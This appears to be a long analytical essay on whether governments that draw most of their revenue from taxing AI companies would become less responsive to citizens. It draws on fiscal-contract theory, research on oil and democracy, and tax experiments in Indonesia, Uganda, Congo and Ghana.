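People can also influence a ruler by refusing to pay taxes, which is the basis of the fiscal contract. The political scientist Margaret Levi built a theory of government around this possibility in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her theory, rulers want as much revenue as they can get, but their bargaining power and the cost of collecting taxes limit them. People pay willingly, which Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, if they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay too. The threat of punishment makes most of the others pay.

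Levi's limits fit into McGuire and Olson's formula as two further costs. The ruler's surplus becomes

*T* × *Y* − *G* − (tax withheld) − (cost of collection),

and a concession to taxpayers is worth making if it saves more on the last two items than it costs him.

Suppose people in the example threaten to withhold a quarter of their taxes by striking or hiding income. Carrying out the threat would cost the government 20% of its revenue in the first year (6 out of 30), 6% in year 30 (8 out of 137), and little more than 1% in year 50 (10 out of 744).

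Over time, the tax strike would withhold more money but a smaller share of the budget. A ruler who valued every unit of money equally would give up more to prevent it in year 50 than in year 0. However, real governments usually care disproportionately about losses that are large relative to their budgets. A government that suddenly loses a fifth of its revenue may be unable to pay the police, while one that loses 1% can borrow. As their share of revenue shrinks, taxpayers lose leverage partly because the government can wait for them to give up.

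People also lose their leverage over the government if the restriction they demand becomes more expensive over time. In the first year it costs the government 0.1, so a ruler who would lose 6 in a tax strike would agree to it at once. By year 46 the restriction costs more than the strike would, and he would rather let people withhold the money. If people could withhold all their taxes, the restriction would not cost more than the strike until year 62.

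Subsidies don't have this problem. If people could withhold all the tax they owed, a ruler would do better to pay the subsidy in every year of the example. It would cost 16 at the start, when the lost tax would be 24, and 26 in year 50, when the lost tax would be 39. The subsidy and the tax at risk both grow with human output, so even a revenue-maximising ruler might keep paying for human work indefinitely, provided that people could still withhold most of their tax and he couldn't force them to pay.

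#### Mobility

AI companies can make a different kind of threat, because they can move some of their assets elsewhere. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) argue that governments that need revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people they want to tax, and that taxpayers may get a better bargain the more mobile their assets are. They use a model based on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe to predict which parts of the private sector gain control over policy when a government needs money.

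The leverage of a group depends on how much tax it pays and how much of its tax base it can remove:

revenue at risk = (share of the base that can leave) × (tax paid).

Suppose AI companies could move half of their business abroad, while people could move or hide only 5% of their output. In the first year, AI companies pay 6 in tax and could withdraw 3, while people pay 24 and could withdraw 1.2. The companies therefore have more than twice as much leverage as people, although they supply only a fifth of the revenue. They would have more leverage from the start as long as they were more than four times as mobile as people.

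The fall in the human share of revenue adds to this imbalance but may not be the main cause. By year 30, AI companies could remove 52 units of revenue, while people could remove less than 2. If the companies could move only 5% of their business, the same share as people, they could remove about 5 units, compared with about 2 for people. The imbalance therefore depends largely on how hard it is for AI companies to leave and on whether the government taxes things they cannot take with them, such as sales to residents.

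The companies' demands are a separate question. A firm that sells to hospitals might fight the restriction hard, while a chipmaker might care only about its tax bill.

#### Evidence from pre-modern states

It is hard to test whether rulers give more to the people who fund them, because most modern states both raise broad taxes and hold elections. In *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, Blanton and Fargher (2009) studied 30 pre-modern states, including Ming China, classical Athens and the African kingdoms of Asante and Lozi. They distinguished between taxes on the broad population and what they call external revenue, such as the profits of royal estates, conquest, trade monopolies and slave labour. They scored each state on public goods such as roads, water supplies, public safety and food distribution.

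States that depended mainly on external revenue provided fewer public goods and had less developed bureaucracies, and their subjects tended to have less control over the ruler. But states with mixed revenue, roughly half from each source, did not differ statistically from states funded mainly by taxes on the population. In the worked example, people still supply half of the revenue after 16 years. If the same pattern held for AI revenue, the effect on public goods might stay small until AI companies supplied most of the money.

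Thirty cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the causation may also run the other way, since people may be more willing to pay a ruler who already maintains the roads. Blanton and Fargher also tried to measure how easily people could leave a state, but the results were mixed and hard to interpret, so this sample gives little support to Bates and Lien's claim about mobility. AI revenue doesn't fit clearly into either category, because governments would collect it through ordinary taxes but from a small part of the population, as they did with much external revenue.

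### If the government needs votes

A democratic government has to win elections as well as raise money, which considerably changes the predictions of McGuire and Olson's theory. Olson assumes that democratic politicians are as selfish as his bandit and will tax the whole country to reward their supporters if that wins elections. But a majority of voters also earns money in the market, so it loses income when high taxes or poor public services damage the economy, while an autocrat loses only tax revenue. The majority therefore taxes less than the autocrat and is willing to spend more on things that raise output.

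In the same symbols, suppose that the majority earns a share *F* of human-sector income and controls the tax revenue. It receives

*T* + (1 − *T*) × *F*

of every extra unit of human output. With a tax rate of 30% and *F* of 60%, this comes to 0.72. Spending on the human sector is then worthwhile if each unit adds about 1.4 units of output, compared with 3.3 for the autocrat. The human share of government revenue again makes no difference. What would weaken the majority's stake is a fall in *F*. If most voters came to live on dividends or benefits and earned only 20% of human-sector income, the threshold would rise to 2.3.

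This gives voters a reason to want good schools, but not a reason to want human teachers. A majority that cared only about income could take the AI tax revenue in cash, let AI systems run the schools, and be better off. Voters will protect the reserved role only if enough of them value human work itself, need the jobs, or distrust the alternative.

#### When staying in power is worth more

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* treats real governments as mixtures of a selfish autocracy and an ideal democracy. Politicians also want to stay in office, and AI revenue could make office much more valuable. Gordon and Wilson include this motive in their more general model, where officials are more likely to keep their jobs when residents are better off. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) studies the reverse case, in which an autocratic elite may lose power by developing the country,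 because roads and other infrastructure help its opponents organise.

In Robinson's model, income from natural resources does not change how much output a new road adds, but it makes power more valuable, so the elite becomes more afraid of losing it and builds fewer roads. The share of revenue can therefore affect spending indirectly. An autocrat might see a protected sector as similarly dangerous, because judges can rule against him and teachers can strike.

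A simple version of this reasoning covers both cases. Let *V* be the value of staying in power and *p* the change in the chance of staying that one unit of spending brings. The government gains from the spending if

*T* × *H<sub>G</sub>* + *p* × *V* ≥ 1.

*p* is positive if the spending wins votes and negative if it strengthens the ruler's opponents. For illustration, suppose power is worth one year's revenue and each unit of spending changes the chance of keeping power by 0.2 percentage points. The table shows how much human output a unit of spending then has to add.

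| Effect of spending on the government's hold on power | Year 0 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wins votes | 3.1 | 2.4 | Nothing |
| Strengthens opponents | 3.5 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

As AI revenue grows, the elected government becomes more willing to pay for human work and the autocrat becomes less willing. By year 50, the elected government would pay for human work even if it added nothing to output, because the votes alone would justify the spending, while the autocrat would refuse a programme that added eight units of output for every unit spent.

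The result depends mostly on the assumption that a unit of spending wins as many votes in a rich society as in a poor one. Teachers whose neighbours become wealthy may expect more before they reward the government with their votes. If the number of votes won per unit of spending fell in proportion as the economy grew, the thresholds would stay at their year 0 levels. The prospect of winning votes would still favour spending on people, but growing AI revenue would not strengthen that incentive.

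Robinson also argues that the evidence on predatory states does not support the view that rulers govern better when they have a larger stake in the economy or a longer time horizon. A ruler who plans to stay for thirty years has more to lose if he is overthrown.

#### Votes and restrictions

Year 62 no longer matters once the calculation includes votes. The restriction costs at most 2% of revenue. If an elected government values staying in power at one year's revenue, it should keep the restriction as long as doing so raises its chance of re-election by more than 2 percentage points, however little tax the human sector pays. In year 30, a gain of 1.5 points would be enough.

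Governments have given up much more than 2% of their revenue for a policy, sometimes with bad results. Gordon and Wilson cite Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol in the Soviet Union, which sharply reduced sales of a heavily taxed product. The lost revenue created a large budget deficit, and rapid inflation followed. A restriction that costs 2% of revenue, with the loss growing slowly over decades, is unlikely to cause such a crisis.

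Voters may object to the restriction for their own reasons, though. By year 50 it prevents AI systems from producing 47 units of output, more than a third of everything the human sector makes. If that output would have reached people as cheaper medical care or a larger dividend, many of them might vote to lift the restriction. Their votes could therefore depend heavily on how the government shares out AI's gains. An equal dividend from taxes on AI would help people who have lost their jobs, but it would also give every voter a small financial interest in removing restrictions on AI. Higher wages in human-run schools and clinics would give at least some voters a financial interest in keeping them.

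Small groups complicate this further, because a determined minority may care more about one policy than everyone else combined. Olson notes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. By the same reciprocal rule that applies to the autocrat, such a lobby has a reason to stop seeking favours only when they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. The same is true of a teachers' union defending its members' jobs and an AI company that wants to replace those teachers.

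Votes can also give people power over money they did not earn. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, applies Levi's theory to a state where politicians bargained with a poor majority. It suggests that this bargaining led Athens to seek as much revenue as the bargaining power of the rich allowed. A population that lived mainly on AI taxes might likewise use its votes to demand more from the companies, even if it paid little tax itself.

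All of this requires elections that the government can lose. Higher AI revenue makes it more valuable to win elections, but also to rig or cancel them. A government that could keep a budget of 744 by winning over teachers and nurses could also spend some of that budget on making their votes count for less.

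## Does revenue from oil make governments less democratic?

Oil-funded states are the closest real example of governments that can cover their spending without taxing most of their people. Oil money seems to have helped autocracies survive since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is and whether oil causes it.

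### How oil money could free a ruler

In a 1987 book, Hazem Beblawi narrowed Mahdavy's definition of a rentier state, which had required only substantial rents from abroad. Beblawi added that the rents must go directly to the state and that only a few people can be involved in producing them, while the majority distribute or spend the money. In the same book, Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with enough oil revenue will tax its people lightly or not at all, which makes them less likely to demand a say in how it governs.

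*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) draws on this work and many case studies to describe three mechanisms, which could all operate at once. In the first, the rentier effect, the government discourages dissent by taxing people lightly and handing out jobs and favours. It may also use its wealth to stop merchants or civic groups from becoming independent of the state. In the second, the repression effect, people want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but the government can afford enough soldiers and police to deny it to them.

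The modernisation effect works through society rather than the state. In many theories of democracy, economic growth creates educated, specialised workers who can organise and whose skills give them bargaining power. An economy that grows by pumping oil needs few such workers, so a country can get rich without the social changes that usually come with wealth. AI could also produce growth without skilled workers, though most people in rich countries have already been to school.

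Some Middle East specialists doubted the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand an account of how their money was spent. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

### Ross's tests

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). He found that countries with large oil exports relative to GDP scored lower five years later than one would expect from their income, religion, earlier score and a few other characteristics. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs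 many people and usually brings the state little rent.

The predicted damage was much smaller in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people with no oil exports starts to export $10 billion worth a year. If its average income is $800, it loses 0.93 points within five years. If its average income is $8,000, about the level of Mexico or Malaysia at the time, it loses only 0.16. But those exports would make up nearly 40% of the poorer economy and about 6% of the richer one, so this result does not show that a rich country could safely draw most of its income from one source.

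To find out how oil had its effect, Ross added a measure of each mechanism to the calculation. If oil works by keeping taxes low, for example, its estimated effect should shrink when he includes taxes. It shrank by 17% for taxes, 7% for government spending and 6% for military spending. Including the government's size relative to the economy, a rough indicator of its power to prevent independent groups from forming, did not change the estimate.

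These tests are crude, but they suggest that low taxes explain only a modest part of the link between oil and autocracy. Ross also found an effect of taxes after one year, but not after two or three. This is a problem for the argument about AI revenue, which relies heavily on the idea that governments listen to the people they tax.

Ross returned to taxation in 2004, again using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He distinguished two versions of the claim that taxation leads to representation. In the first, people resent taxes as such and demand a say whenever taxes rise. In the second, they object to paying more than they get back in government services. He found support only for the second. Higher taxes tended to make countries more democratic if they rose relative to what the government provided, but not otherwise. A government with plenty of AI revenue could provide good services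 while taxing its citizens very little, which would give them little reason to object on this ground.

### Comparing countries with their own past

Ross's main results depend partly on comparisons between countries, which may differ in ways nobody has measured. Saudi Arabia has far more oil than Costa Rica, but it also has a different history and different neighbours. Researchers often deal with this problem by using fixed effects, which compare each country only with its own baseline. Saudi Arabia's democracy score has always been low, so under this method the country is evidence that oil harms democracy only if its score falls when its oil income rises. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used fixed effects.

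Comparing a country with its own past can miss oil's effect on autocracies, which cannot become much less democratic when the money arrives. If oil money keeps an autocrat in power for another thirty years, his country's democracy score stays the same, and the comparison shows no change.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the best-known case that there is no resource curse in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy appeared to decline in only eight of these countries as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They also compared 163 countries using fixed effects and found that higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

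Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected that the study of 53 countries had no control group. Suppose the average oil country's democracy score rises from 35 to 45 over thirty years, while the average score elsewhere rises from 45 to 65. The gap between the two groups would have doubled, but anyone who looked only at the oil countries would conclude that oil had done no harm and might even have helped. Something similar happened after about 1980, when oil countries became more democratic, but more slowly than the rest.

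The lack of a control group cannot explain all of Haber and Menaldo's results. One of their tests compared 163 countries, including many without oil, and another compared oil producers with other countries in the same region. Andersen and Ross responded to these results by arguing that the data covered too long a period.

### What changed in the 1970s

No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in today's terms, before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so researchers can learn nothing about oil states from most of the two centuries in the data. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

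The table gives the chance of a transition to democracy in any one year. Oil producers here are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

The rate at which oil-producing autocracies became democratic hardly changed after 1980, while other countries began to democratise more than twice as fast. If the rates for 1981–2002 held for 20 years, about 53% of autocracies without oil would become democratic, compared with 27% of those with oil. Among the largest producers, with more than $500 of oil income per person, the rate was 0.74% a year, or 14% over 20 years. So the oil curse was mainly that autocracies with oil resisted a wave of democratisation that spread through much of the world.

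Once Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980, they found that oil made governments less democratic, even with fixed effects. The size of the effect depended on the year they chose for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They estimated that oil explained only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984.

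Andersen and Ross could not prove that nationalisation was responsible, because the data on when each government took control were too poor. But if they are right, the danger depends on how much of the profit the government collects. A state that let AI companies keep nearly all their profits would resemble an oil-producing state of the 1950s, with a large industry that brought the government little money.

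### Measuring government revenue directly

Most studies measure how much oil a country produces or exports, but the theory is about where its government gets its money. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) tested the theory more directly, using revenue data from about 155 countries between 1990 and 2010. They counted everything a government collects from oil and mining as non-tax revenue, even if the law calls it a tax on company profits. They reasoned that this money comes from a narrow source and requires little bargaining with citizens.

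Countries that raise little ordinary tax are rarely democratic. In 29 countries, these taxes supplied less than 60% of government revenue on average. Only three of them, Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela, had an average democracy score of at least 50 out of 100.

Estimates of how much of this is due to revenue depend heavily on the statistical method. Using one method, Prichard and colleagues estimated that raising a country's non-tax revenue from Senegal's average of 1.5% of GDP to Nigeria's 22% would lower its democracy score by 6 points in the short term and 43 points in the long run. A different method put the long-run loss at 31 points. When they applied Haber and Menaldo's method to the new data, the results implied a long-run loss of only 5 to 7 points. All three long-run estimates are statistically significant, but a 5-point loss would barely be noticeable, while a 43-point loss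 could turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

The 43-point estimate is so large because the losses build up. The calculation assumes that about 86% of any change in a country's score carries over to the next year. A loss of 6 points shrinks to about 5, the country loses another 6, and the total grows until it levels off at about 43. If only 80% carried over, it would level off at about 30. A small error in estimating how much carries over can therefore change the long-run result substantially.

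The evidence that taxing people makes a country more democratic was weaker. When Prichard and colleagues looked at tax revenue separately, higher revenue was associated with more democracy in some analyses and less in others, and often there was no clear relationship. The positive results are also hard to interpret, because democracy can raise tax revenue. People may pay more willingly when they trust the government, and voters may demand services that cost money. The data showed signs of influence in both directions.

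These results fit the fiscal contract less well than the idea that outside money helps rulers resist their opponents. An autocrat with plenty of AI revenue could pay for police and patronage whether or not he also taxed his subjects.

### When the oil runs down

If oil money protects autocrats, they should become more vulnerable when it declines. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores were on average 9 percentage points higher than predicted from the general trend among these countries. The gain was about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980. Where it peaked earlier, the gain was about 8 points and not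 statistically significant.

The order of events also fits the theory. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Over the same period, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. State violence didn't change much at first, but fell sharply after about ten years.

Other events might have coincided with the peaks, although Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely. The effect of losing oil money is also hard to separate from the effect of losing money in general. A government whose budget shrinks by 10% of GDP may have to cut salaries and subsidies, which could cause protests whatever the source of the lost money. AI revenue may never decline in this way. If it kept growing, an autocrat would not face the shortage that seems to have weakened many oil-funded rulers.

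### Whether oil is the cause

Much of the remaining dispute concerns which countries come to rely on oil. In *The Institutions Curse* (2016), Menaldo argued that governments too weak to collect ordinary taxes turn to oil and minerals instead. If so, weak institutions could explain both the dependence on oil and the lack of democracy. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using petroleum geology, which no government can choose, to separate the effect of having oil from the decision to produce it. It finds that oil production makes countries less democratic and makes it harder for them to develop the ability to collect taxes. The results also suggest that countries with better institutions are more likely to produce oil, so ordinary comparisons would understate the harm oil does.

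The data may also be misleading because oil can affect which countries exist. *Correcting the Resource Curse*, a summary of research that draws on the history of the Arabian Peninsula, calls this survivorship bias. Oil may have helped some small monarchies remain separate states when larger neighbours would otherwise have absorbed them. Such a state appears in the data as an oil-rich autocracy, even though oil preserved it and did not make it undemocratic. In his 2001 study, Ross found that allowing for the Arabian Peninsula reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, but the effect remained statistically significant. Prichard and colleagues' results weakened only slightly when they left out the Middle East and North Africa.

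Reviewers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Ross (2015) considers the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, while Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from a consensus than they were a decade earlier. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative overall link between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region and type of institution. *New Evidence on the Oil-Democracy Nexus Utilising the Varieties of Democracy Data* (2020), which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, found that the evidence that oil hinders democracy depended on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for.

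Since about 1980, oil revenue still seems more likely than not to have made autocracies less democratic than they would otherwise have been, though the size of the effect is much less certain. The effect appears in data on government revenue, in studies based on geology and in countries where production fell, and no single flaw would explain all of these results.

### Autocracies and democracies

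Oil money might stabilise any government, since elected governments can also use it to keep voters happy and opponents quiet. The political scientist Kevin Morrison argued in 2009 that non-tax revenue strengthens democracies as well as autocracies, which would be good news for a democracy with a growing AI industry. But two later studies, one by Andersen and Aslaksen and one by Wiens, Poast and Clark, found that resource wealth prolonged autocracies and made little difference to democracies.

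Prichard and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about non-tax revenue. The table shows their estimates of the chance that a country changes its form of government in any one year. The estimates are for a developing country at peace, with an average income of about $2,670 a year.

| Source of government revenue | An autocracy becomes democratic | A democracy becomes autocratic |
|---|---|---|
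| Non-tax revenue is 2% of GDP | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Non-tax revenue is 20% of GDP | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary taxes are 90% of revenue | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary taxes are 20% of revenue | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Autocracies with a large amount of non-tax revenue are much less likely to become democracies. In democracies, revenue of this kind doubles the estimated risk of breakdown, but the increase is not statistically significant. Democracies seem to be in much more danger when they collect little ordinary tax, with a 7.4% risk of breakdown each year, compared with 0.7% for those that collect more.

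The 7.4% is very uncertain, since the 95% range runs from zero to about 19%. The data include only 16 transitions to autocracy between 1990 and 2010, compared with 46 to democracy, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect of oil on democracies. Weak tax collection may also be a symptom of a weak state, which might be unable to control its army either. A rich democracy that chose to cut other taxes because revenue from AI companies covered its spending would be in a different position.

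Averages may also hide large differences between countries. Masi and Ricciuti studied giant oil discoveries in 12 countries one at a time. To estimate what would have happened without the oil, they compared each country with a combination of other countries chosen to resemble it before the discovery. The effects differed from country to country.

Oil's effect on democracy can be hard to identify even in a single country. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off Guyana in 2015, and the country's democracy has weakened during the boom that followed. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll blame political tensions that began long before the discovery. They think electoral reform and a stronger commitment to democratic norms within the parties may do more good than better management of the oil money.

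### Countries that are democratic before the money arrives

A rich country that is already a democracy when AI revenue arrives has an advantage over most oil states. The best-supported effect of oil is that it helps autocrats put off free elections, and such a country would already be holding them. It would also have courts, political parties and a tax office that predate the revenue.

But no rich democracy, including Norway, has yet depended on oil revenue as heavily as the argument about AI predicts governments will depend on taxing AI. Among the 29 countries where ordinary taxes supplied less than 60% of revenue, only the three already mentioned were roughly democratic on average, and none was rich by Norwegian standards. Andersen and colleagues now include one of the three, Venezuela, among the oil states that are significantly less democratic than similar countries without oil. These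 studies therefore provide little evidence about a rich democracy that gets 80% of its revenue from a few AI companies. They also measure only elections and political freedoms, not whether a government protects human work.

It may matter whether AI revenue replaces taxes on people or is added to them. The estimates for democracies are uncertain, but they suggest that losing ordinary taxation is more dangerous than gaining other revenue. A government that kept taxing wages and consumer spending might keep more of its ties to its citizens. But it would have to explain to voters why it still taxed them when it no longer needed the money.

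The greater danger from AI revenue may come after a democracy has broken down for some other reason, such as a coup or a state of emergency that never ends. At the rates in the table, an autocracy with non-tax revenue of 2% of GDP would take an average of 24 years to become democratic, while one with non-tax revenue of 20% would take more than 200. The second figure is very imprecise, and both come from poorer countries. But if AI revenue worked the same way, a breakdown that might once have lasted a generation could become practically permanent.

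## Do citizens demand less when the money is not their taxes?

Comparisons between countries cannot show why people in an oil-funded autocracy put up with their government. They may not care much how it spends money that didn't come from their taxes, or they may care but fear the police. The reason matters for AI revenue, because a democracy could keep its elections and still govern badly if voters stopped paying attention. Experiments that tax some people and not others suggest that paying taxes makes people more demanding, but the effects are mostly modest. In Ghana and Uganda, people demanded as much over oil and aid money as over taxes.

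### Paying a tax

Blora is a poor farming district on the Indonesian island of Java that expected large revenues from a nearby oil and gas field. For the experiment in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), Paler sent canvassers to 1,863 randomly selected adults in 93 Blora villages shortly before a local election in 2010. The canvassers paid each person about half a day's farm wage and explained the district budget.

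Half of the participants received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40). The canvasser took back 4,000 as a simulated tax and told them, as an illustration, that taxes supplied 40% of the district's revenue. The other half received 10,000 rupiah, paid no tax, and heard that 80% of the revenue came from the central government, natural resources and other windfalls. Both groups ended up with 10,000 rupiah, so any difference between them had to come from the tax payment or what the canvassers said about the budget.

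| Response | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess at the share of revenue that comes from taxes | 10% | 38% |
| Want to learn more about how the district spends its money | 76% | 81% |
| Say the money in the budget belongs to citizens | 77% | 80% |
| Say the budget is relevant to their daily life | 84% | 89% |
| Say people can get the district government to do what they want | 78% | 76% |
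| Returned a postcard about the government's performance | 79% | 78% |

The tax increased people's curiosity about the budget about half as much as finishing primary school did. But it did not make them more willing to walk about ten minutes to a mailbox to return the postcard, which let them tell the election candidates whether they were satisfied with the district government. Both groups returned it equally often.

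The tax group did not feel more powerful either, although the fiscal contract implies that it should. People who thought taxes supplied more than a third of the budget were no more likely to believe they could influence the district government. They were slightly more likely to think of the money as their own, and Paler considers this the most likely reason for their greater interest in how the government spent it.

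Other researchers reran the published analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of its eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications. This makes calculation errors less likely, but nobody has repeated the experiment itself in another district.

Laboratory games in Uganda produced a clearer effect. Lucy Martin, a political scientist, had one player act as a citizen and another as a leader who decided how to share out a group fund. The citizen could then pay to punish the leader. In one version, untaxed citizens started with 5 units of money, while taxed citizens started with 10 and paid 5 in tax. Both therefore had 5 units when the leader decided, and because the game was played once between strangers, neither could gain financially by punishing the leader.

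Taxation nevertheless made citizens 12% more willing to punish leaders. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equally large missed gain. Suppose the leader gives the citizen 3 units and keeps the rest. Taxed and untaxed citizens both finish with 8, but the untaxed citizen started with 5 and gained 3, while the taxed citizen started with 10 and lost 2. Any further unit the leader keeps feels like a loss to the taxed citizen and a smaller bonus to the untaxed one.

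Paler looked for the same reaction in Blora and did not find it. People who have just lost 4,000 rupiah should be unusually keen to gamble to win it back, but the tax group was no keener than the windfall group. Perhaps the payment felt too artificial, since participants had owned the money for only a few minutes.

The games provide narrower evidence than the Indonesian experiment. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* reports a sample of 371 Kampala residents, and a player in a game can punish a leader without needing thousands of other people to do the same. But Martin found that the effect rose to 30% among the participants with the most experience of paying taxes. Those people may have differed in other ways, such as having steadier jobs. If the experience itself explains the larger effect, the habit of holding leaders to account might weaken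 among people who had never paid a tax on their earnings.

### Knowing how the government spends the money

Citizens may also demand less when revenue is a windfall because they know less about it. A taxpayer at least sees her own bill. When an oil company pays the government directly, few citizens know how much the government received, so officials can steal some of it and still provide enough services to keep voters satisfied.

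Paler tested this in the same experiment by telling half of each group how the district had spent its budget. Participants had guessed that about 55% went on services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was 30%. The information changed opinions much more than the tax did. In both groups, the share who thought their leaders were doing a worse job than expected rose from about a third to more than three quarters.

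Among participants who had not received the bad news about spending, the tax group was about 6 percentage points more likely than the windfall group to use the postcard to criticise the government. Among those who had received it, the difference was not significant. The news made the windfall group more critical but had no detectable effect on the tax group. It also made both groups more interested in the budget, so the tax group remained more interested than the windfall group.

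So people did not tolerate waste just because the money came from someone else. A government funded by AI companies could keep its citizens fairly well informed by publishing what the companies paid and how it spent the money. But it would have to choose to do so, or citizens would have to insist, and the windfall group in Blora was somewhat less interested in such information.

### A visit from the tax collector

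A simulated tax may be a poor substitute for a real one. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studies a real tax that most people had never paid before, in Kananga, a city of about one million in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Kananga is the capital of a province that had recently lost its diamond-rich territory when the national government redrew the boundaries. The province's finance minister said this had cut revenue by 40%. The governor turned to the property tax, which for most owners was about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for a typical household.

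In 2016, the government sent tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. They registered the owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for the money. Owners elsewhere were still supposed to go to the tax ministry and pay. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

Weigel measured political participation by working with the government to invite property owners to public meetings and give them forms for anonymously evaluating its performance. Owners had to travel to the city centre to attend a meeting or deliver a form, which cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. In the neighbourhoods without collectors, 16% of the owners surveyed did at least one of these. The campaign raised this share by 5 percentage points, or nearly a third.

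People's questions about their tax bills do not fully explain the increase in participation. Only 12% of the questions at the meetings asked for clarification of the tax system, and more people returned the evaluation forms, which did not mention taxes. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

It's less clear why the campaign had this effect. Households that paid took part no more often than registered households that didn't pay. For payers to account for the whole increase, paying would have had to raise their participation by more than 40 percentage points. Registration mattered more, since households with a tax number were about 4 points more likely to take part than those the collectors had missed. At the meetings, many people demanded better services or more say in politics before they would pay.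 One asked why residents should pay when the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods.

Weigel thinks bargaining explains this pattern best. Once the government had asked for money, people had something to withhold. But the campaign may also have persuaded residents that the government was worth talking to. They came to believe that it knew more about them, raised more money and wasted less of it than they had thought. The effect seemed larger in neighbourhoods with little previous contact with the state.

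Both explanations make it risky to apply the result to a rich country that stops taxing wages. Its citizens would already know that the government was capable, and would still deal with it through schools, benefit offices and elections. But the government would be handing out money, and nobody gains leverage by threatening to refuse a benefit. The bargaining effect therefore seems more likely to disappear than the effect of contact with the government.

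The Kananga study also shows only what happened when taxation began, and ending taxation may not have the opposite effect. According to a summary by the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), a research centre, the study cannot show whether participation falls as people get used to the tax. If it does, ending taxation might reduce participation only slightly in rich countries, where people have long been taxed.

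### Money that people already regard as theirs

The strongest evidence against the fiscal contract comes from Ghana and Uganda. In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues asked large, representative samples in both countries to take action to scrutinise government spending, and varied whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. About half of the participants signed a petition and donated money, and they were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil or aid.

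The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), gives two possible reasons. Much of the tax people pay in these countries is value-added tax, which is included in the price of what they buy, so they may hardly notice it. And many people already feel that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source.

Signing a petition is easier than joining a protest or voting against one's own party, so the experiments might miss a difference that appears only when action is harder. Uganda had also not begun to produce oil commercially, so its citizens were reacting to money they expected and had not yet spent years watching officials spend it.

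*Owning It* tests the second reason directly, with laboratory-style experiments in both countries and a nationally representative one in Uganda. People who felt more strongly that public money was theirs put more pressure on their leaders. Simple interventions could strengthen people's sense that oil and aid money was theirs, and they then demanded as much as they did over taxes.

The feeling of ownership helps explain why these results differ from those in Indonesia. In Blora, 77% of the windfall group already said that the money in the budget belonged to citizens, so the tax could not add much to that feeling. In Martin's games, an untaxed player had no previous connection with the fund and no reason to think of it as hers. Taxation may therefore have its largest effect when nothing else gives people a claim to the money.

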